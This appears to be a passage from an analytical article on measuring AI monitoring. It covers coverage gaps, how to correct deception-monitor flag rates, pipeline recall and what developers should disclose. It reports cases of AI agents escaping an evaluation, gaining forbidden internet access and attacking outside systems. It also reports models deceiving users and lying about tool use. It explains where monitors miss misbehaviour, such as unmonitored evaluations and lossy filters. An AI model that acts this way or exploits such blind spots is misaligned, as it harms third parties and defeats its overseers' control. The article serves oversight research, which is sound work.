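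No monitor was running on that evaluation. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on Codex, its coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The Codex monitor therefore had zero recall on the Hugging Face attack, regardless of how well it worked on Codex. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), examines safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the incident.

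In March, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring. The figure did not cover other traffic. Outside evaluators later estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for internal Codex agents, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

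Even when all traffic is counted, the share of traffic monitored can differ from the share of serious misbehaviour monitored, because misbehaviour is not spread evenly. If unmonitored evaluations made up 1% of a company's traffic but contained 40 of its 100 serious cases, monitoring would cover 99% of traffic but only 60% of serious cases. A monitor with 80% recall on the traffic it covers would catch 48 of the 100. Raising its recall to 100% would catch 12 more, while extending it to the evaluations at the same recall would catch 32 more.

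An evaluation that turns off some safeguards and rewards models for breaking into software is a likely place for such a concentration. One reason to leave it unmonitored is that a monitor built for ordinary coding work might flag nearly every run, since attacking software is the task. A monitor for this kind of evaluation would need a narrower definition of misbehaviour, such as any action against a system outside the test environment.

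### The replay

OpenAI later replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, suggesting that the missing coverage mattered a great deal. The attack lasted a weekend, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI took about another week to work out what had happened.

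However, the replay is weak evidence about the new system's recall on single transcripts. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a monitor that caught only 1% of such agents would still be almost certain to flag at least one if its errors were independent. The errors would not be fully independent, because the agents were doing similar things and most ran on the same model. But a monitor still has many more chances to notice an attack by hundreds of agents than to notice one agent doing something similar. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it built the new system, so the replay cannot show how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

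An early alert also does not guarantee an early response. Jackson and Ford recount that in late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an automated security flag led another team to evidence of the message board and of activity linked to the test. On 5 July, an outage on the board triggered a security incident. The attack on Hugging Face happened on 11 July, two weeks after the automated flag.

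## GPT-5's deception monitor and the estimation of misbehaviour rates

OpenAI monitors its internal agents to find individual incidents that someone can stop or investigate. Developers also use monitors to estimate how often a model misbehaves, by running a monitor on a sample of traffic and reporting the share it flags. That share includes the monitor's false alarms and leaves out its misses, so it can differ from the true rate.

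The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a monitor that reads chains of thought to detect deception. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by claiming that the model completed a task when it did not. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the previous reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

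OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. It measured these on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and did not publish what share of them were deceptive.

Readers can easily mistake the flag rates for deception rates. For example, a commentary from AEI, a US think tank, reported that o3 "had deceptive reasoning in about 4.8 percent of responses".

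### Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

A monitor's flag rate follows the same formula as the rejection rate for permission prompts. With *b*, *r* and *f* as before:

flag rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f* = *f* + *b* × (*r* − *f*)

Subtracting *f* and dividing by (*r* − *f*) gives the true rate:

*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this correction for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is.

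OpenAI did not report the false positive rate, *f*, but it can be calculated if the precision of 81% holds for o3's traffic. Of every 10,000 o3 responses, the monitor flags 480, of which about 389 are deceptive and 91 are not. The monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses, so there are about 463 in total, and the other 9,537 responses are not deceptive. The false positive rate is therefore 91 / 9,537, or about 0.96%.

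If the monitor has the same recall and false positive rate on GPT-5, the true rate there is:

*b* = (0.021 − 0.0096) / (0.84 − 0.0096) ≈ 1.4%

| Per 10,000 responses | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 480 | 210 |
| True flags | 389 | 116 |
| False flags | 91 | 94 |
| Misses | 74 | 22 |
| Deceptive responses | 463 | 138 |
| Precision | 81% | 55% |

For o3, false flags and misses nearly cancel out, so the flag rate of 4.8% is close to the true rate of 4.6%. They do not cancel for GPT-5, because there is less deception to miss but about the same number of false flags. In this calculation, deception falls by 70% from o3 to GPT-5, but flags fall by only 56%.

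The monitor has not changed, but its precision drops from 81% to 55% because the model has improved. Staff who review the flags might wrongly conclude that the monitor has got worse.

If the published precision and recall applied to both models, GPT-5's true rate would be 2.0%. However, for precision to stay at 81%, the false positive rate would have to fall by more than half, to about 0.4%.

### How much depends on the false positive rate

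The calculation assumed that OpenAI's validation dataset resembled o3's traffic. If half of the dataset's conversations had been deceptive, as in AutoMonitor-Bench, a precision of 81% would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. The rate on real traffic cannot be that high, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. So either deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the dataset, or the non-deceptive ones were harder to judge than those in real traffic.

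The table shows the corrected rates for other false positive rates, with recall fixed at 84%.

| False positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, GPT-5 | Fall | Precision on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 63% | 77% |
| 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 70% | 55% |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 82% | 29% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96% | 5% |

If the monitor's error rates are the same for both models, deception fell by at least as much as the flags did. GPT-5's rate of deceiving users is much less certain, and could be anywhere from almost zero to one response in 40.

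Small errors in the monitor's measured performance also matter more for GPT-5. If precision on o3's traffic were 75% instead of 81%, the estimate for GPT-5 would be 1.0%, and if it were 87%, the estimate would be 1.7%. The correction assumes that recall and the false positive rate are known exactly. The documentation for a Bristol Vaccine Centre software package says that knowing them exactly is very hard to achieve in practice.

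A false positive rate above 2.1% would make GPT-5's corrected rate negative. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for the same correction, a negative result means the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

The correction also fails when the flag rate is higher than the assumed recall. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, and a classifier flagged 87% of o3's responses and 9% of GPT-5's as deceptive. Correcting o3's figure with the error rates above gives 104%. Those rates evidently do not apply to this test, perhaps because a false claim about a missing image is easier to detect than most deception in ordinary conversations.

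### When recall differs between models

The monitor might also catch a smaller share of GPT-5's deception than of o3's. In the table, the false positive rate stays at 0.96% while recall on GPT-5 varies.

| Recall on GPT-5 | True rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 84% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 1.9% |
| 42% | 2.8% |
| 26% | 4.6% |

GPT-5 would be as deceptive as o3 only if the monitor's recall had fallen to about 26%, so GPT-5 is probably at least somewhat less deceptive. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's, on average, in its chain-of-thought evaluations. This makes such a large fall in recall less likely, although those evaluations cover other behaviour and use a score that combines recall with the true negative rate.

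A smaller fall in recall is quite plausible. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It chose settings where it had already seen a lot of deception. Such training may work best on the kinds of deception that developers and their monitors already recognise, so that kinds that are harder to detect make up a larger share of the deception that remains.

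For example, suppose that the monitor catches 92% of familiar deception and 33% of subtle deception, and that 400 of o3's 463 deceptive responses were familiar and 63 were subtle. If training reduced the familiar responses to 103 and left the subtle ones unchanged, the monitor would still flag 2.1% of responses. But its recall would have fallen from 84% to 70%, and the true rate of deception would be 1.7% instead of 1.4%.

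Training against deception may also lower the false positive rate by removing borderline responses that used to cause false alarms. If it halved that rate, GPT-5's true deception rate would be 1.9%, and deception would have fallen by 58%.

Some kinds of false alarm may become more common. OpenAI sorted the flags into categories and found that GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one, where the model decides not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. In many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite, so it is debatable whether the model deceived anyone.

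### The floor under a measured rate

As misbehaviour becomes rarer, the flag rate falls towards the false positive rate but not below it. The next table uses a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| True rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.15% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.83% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |

If one model misbehaves in 0.1% of responses and another in 0.01%, their flag rates differ by only 0.07 percentage points. With a few hundred thousand responses from each model, a developer could show that this difference was not due to chance, but could not attribute it to the models' behaviour, because a fall in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.93% would have the same effect. A slight change in the topics that users ask about might cause such a fall.

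Checking flags by hand separates the two models much more clearly. If reviewers read 500 flags from each, they should find about 39 true positives for the first model and about four for the second. Collecting those flags would take only about 50,000 responses per model.

Checking flags by hand also removes the need to know the false positive rate. Multiplying each model's flag rate by its own precision gives the share of responses that are correctly flagged, and these shares can be compared directly if recall is the same for both models. Suppose reviewers had read 200 flags from each model and found 162 correct for o3 and 110 for GPT-5. The shares would be 3.9% for o3 and 1.2% for GPT-5, with a 95% range of about 1.0% to 1.3% for GPT-5.

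The reviewers can also be wrong. OpenAI used a separate grader (a language model that scores responses) to count factual errors, and people agreed with it on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Reviewing flagged traffic also cannot reveal a difference in recall, because measuring recall requires sampling unflagged traffic.

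### Rates per 100,000 responses

OpenAI has since begun to forecast misbehaviour rates before it releases a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. They used graders based on GPT-5 to check the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then ran the same graders on real traffic after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists this method alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing.

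The graders' flag rates on real GPT-5.4 traffic ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses, for reasoning that mentions being tested, to 322, for presenting made-up facts as true. Williams and colleagues report these rates uncorrected and note that the graders "have been validated but may be imperfect".

As with OpenAI's monitor for internal agents, the low flag rates limit how high the false positive rates can be. On this traffic, each of these graders can have a false positive rate of at most roughly 0.3%, well below the 1% estimated for the 2025 monitor. But even a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would account for nearly half of the flags for mentions of being tested, though less than 1% of the flags for made-up facts.

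This limit helps when the flag rate changes a lot between models. Flags for lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. If the false positive rate was the same for both models, it was at most 65 per 100,000, so at least two-thirds of GPT-5.4's flags were correct and the behaviour became more common.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Flags for harassment rose from 56 to 63 per 100,000, but for many categories the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

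OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. This figure measures how well OpenAI can predict its graders' flags, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the result. If half the flags in some category were false both before and after release, the forecast could be perfect even though the reported rate was about twice the share of responses correctly flagged.

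A rate published to many decimal places can also look more certain than it is. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. A false positive rate of 0.01% would account for about ten of those.

Sample size also limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure, even with a perfect grader. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer risks. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 200,000 messages, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

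The simulated conversations can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, and an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The threshold depends on the audit noticing any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If the audit recognised only half of the cases and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double to about 0.006%.

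The evidence for the audit's recall comes from one earlier behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The audit would have found this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues consider the result only limited evidence that the audit would find other misbehaviour.

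## What developers disclose about monitoring and what they should report

Outsiders cannot watch how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them, so they depend on those companies to report how well their monitoring works. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning a monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, found published information about this monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

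### What outsiders can work out

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, but GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective the monitoring is overall. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, but employees may have reported only obvious cases.

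GovAI asks developers to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the review and escalation figures would be weak evidence of how well monitoring catches real attacks.

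Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives some of these figures. Anthropic's fuller monitor reads the model's output and the prompt, which includes the earlier steps of the run. It checked 25% of the calls in which the most common agent software took an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If the company sampled calls independently, a run with ten calls of the first kind had a 94% chance of being checked at least once, so coverage depends heavily on whether it is measured by call or by run. The pipeline did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, which had its own monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the end of August the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

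A second stage discards 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, and researchers review about 50 transcripts a week. To test this stage, Anthropic planted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the stage kept four of them. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion kept is 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not run even this test on the flags from its other monitor, which reads only the model's output. Anthropic also regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

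The pipeline also failed to bring two real incidents to a researcher's attention, probably because its second stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. In both, Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, so they would count as successes in its recall.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed a later report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they read the internal version. It included examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied on that one document, so it doesn't independently measure recall. But it means that a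 reader of the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

### The recall of a whole pipeline

Suppose a company's agents misbehave 1,000 times. The company's monitor covers 90% of these cases and flags 80% of those it covers. Later filters keep 90% of the flags, and reviewers escalate 70% of the cases they read.

| Stage | Rate | Cases remaining | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
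| Coverage | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Monitor | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Later filters | 90% | 648 | 72 |
| Human reviewers | 70% | 454 | 194 |

recall of the pipeline = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 45%

If the company published only the monitor's recall of 80%, readers could not tell that the company acts on fewer than half of the cases. Perfect reviewers would raise that share to 65%, compared with 57% for a perfect monitor, but readers who knew only the recall might expect a better monitor to solve the problem.

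Each stage's rate must be measured only on the cases that the previous stage passed on, as with auto mode's two stages. Suppose a monitor and a filter each catch 80% of the same set of attacks when tested separately. Then 80% of the attacks reach a reviewer if both stages miss the same ones, but only 60% do if they miss different ones. Testing reviewers on unusually clear cases causes a similar error. If they escalated 95% of those cases, the calculation above would give 62% instead of 45%.

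Anthropic's planted test shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards which stage missed a transcript. An early version of the first-stage monitor had flagged four of the same five transcripts, and a later version flagged all five. Anthropic does not say which version it used in the planted test, so either stage could have missed the undetected transcript.

The simplest way to measure a monitoring pipeline's recall is to plant synthetic cases of misbehaviour in live traffic and count how many lead to action. If 45 of 100 do, the pipeline's recall on cases of that kind is between about 35% and 55%. Recording where each case stopped also shows which stage needs work. The developer has to plant cases in unmonitored deployments too, or the result will leave out misbehaviour that is missed because no monitor covers it.

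Low recall matters less when a model misbehaves repeatedly, because there are several chances to detect it. Anthropic relies partly on this effect, and argues that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, it would probably attack several times. Anthropic calculates that if the model decides independently at each of many opportunities, then even at the attack rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, there is a 63% chance that it attacks either never or more than once.

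That 63% includes the cases where the model never attacks. At this attack rate, the model has about a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking exactly once, and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. So if the model does attack, it is more likely to attack once (58%) than several times (42%), and at a lower attack rate, a model that attacks is even more likely to do so only once. The calculation supports Anthropic's view that a single unnoticed attack is unlikely overall, but not the assumption that a model that attacks will give the monitors several chances to catch it.

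### Why developers withhold details

Anthropic says it redacts text that would help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It has another reason to withhold weaknesses in its monitoring: if it published them, a future model could learn about them from search results or training data. The company acknowledges that its safeguards rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity".

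This is a good reason to withhold the description of a weakness, but a much poorer reason to withhold an error rate. A model that knows a pipeline acts on 45% of planted attacks still does not know how to get an attack past it. Coverage is more difficult to disclose, because a list of unmonitored systems would show a model where it could act unobserved. A developer could publish the percentage monitored for each type of deployment without naming the types, and give the names to outside evaluators.

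Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of outside audits is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, try to supply such claims. Their proposal for Apollo Research lists six that an evaluator working inside a company could test. The coverage claim is that monitors run in every internal deployment context. The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which agents operate inside the company outside its control. The trust claim is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models.

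One unmonitored system is enough to falsify the coverage claim. The capability claim is harder to test because no monitor detects everything. The developer would have to state a minimum recall for particular kinds of attack. Evidence on trust is also limited. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, some of them chosen at random. They found few important misses and no sign that the models scoring the transcripts had tampered with the scores, but they could easily have missed something rare with that amount of reading.

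The value of an outside review also depends on its terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project inside OpenAI in which Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. With such a statement, a company can keep details secret and readers can still learn whether those details would have changed the result.

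### A reporting standard for monitors

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem with studies of diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that such a study should report, because readers cannot appraise a study that leaves out essential information. The table lists ten proposed items for reports on monitors and compares them with STARD.

| What to report | Reason | Closest item in STARD 2015 |
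|---|---|---|
| Definition of misbehaviour and unit counted | Changing either can change the error rates of the same monitor | What counts as a positive on the reference standard |
| Source and reliability of reference labels | Wrong labels can outnumber real false alarms | The reference standard, and whether its assessors knew the test result |
| Origin of the bad and benign cases | Error rates depend on the kinds of case | How researchers selected patients, and how severe the disease was |
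| Threshold and when the developer fixed it | A threshold tuned on the test cases makes the monitor look better | The cut-off, and whether researchers chose it in advance |
| Raw counts with confidence intervals | A percentage alone hides a small sample | Test results tabulated against the reference standard, with intervals |
| Recall at stated false positive rates | A monitor can raise its recall by flagging more, and AUROC includes thresholds nobody would use | Estimates of accuracy, at no particular false positive rate |
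| Precision at several base rates | Precision on a test set reflects that set's base rate | None |
| Flags per day | Reviewers can read only so many | None |
| Coverage | A monitor misses everything it does not see | Partly the diagram of how patients moved through the study |
| Delay to detection | A late alert may come after the harm | None |

The gaps in the last column arise mostly because diagnostic studies and monitors have different purposes. A diagnostic study measures how well a test classifies the patients who take it, whereas a monitor runs continuously, some traffic may bypass it, and reviewers have limited time to check its flags.

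Developers should also adopt the STARD item on how researchers handled indeterminate results. A report on a monitor should give the number of cases that reviewers could not label, because leaving them out can make both error rates look lower.

Anthropic's April report shows why it matters which unit a flag rate counts and where the cases come from. Its results include flag rates per completion (a single output), per conversation and per attack strategy, which readers cannot meaningfully average. The fuller monitor flagged 87% of the attacks in one benchmark, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before each attack. Recall measured on cooperative models also may not hold for a model that is trying to avoid detection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems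 monitorable are weakening.

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold, then tests the monitor on 200 synthetic attacks and 60,000 benign sessions. The monitor flags 164 of the attacks and 24 of the benign sessions. Its recall is 82% (76% to 87%) and its false positive rate is 0.04% (0.026% to 0.06%). If it then checks 200,000 sessions a day, the developer could report:

| Assumed base rate | Flags per day | Precision |
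|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,720 | 95% |
| 0.1% | about 240 | 67% |
| 0.01% | about 96 | 17% |

The intervals matter most in the bottom row, where uncertainty in the false positive rate alone means precision could be anywhere from 12% to 24%.

Coverage and delay can matter more than any of these rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

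Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, even if the four were typical. They may not be, since all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

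An average delay can mislead because it leaves out cases that nobody detects. A pipeline that never acts on 55% of cases could still have a median delay of one day among the rest. Developers would do better to report the share of planted cases they acted on within an hour, a day and a week, counted from the agent's action, not from the monitor's flag.

### Sample sizes for rare errors

Gao's formula for setting a threshold also gives the number of benign cases needed to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent benign cases, its false positive rate is at most about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. A test of 300 cases with no false alarms therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases.

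A good monitor may still raise a few false alarms in a test that large, and the developer then needs more cases to establish the same limit.

| False alarms in the test | Benign cases needed to rule out rates above 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,000 |

Even a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 30,000 cases. A developer who expects a rate close to the limit should plan a much larger test. The developer should also choose its size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

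The cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand transcripts from a few repetitive automated jobs contain much less information than the same number from varied work.

Measuring recall takes far fewer cases, though each is harder to produce. About 250 synthetic attacks are enough to estimate a recall near 80% to within five percentage points. A developer who wants that precision for each of four kinds of attack needs about 1,000.
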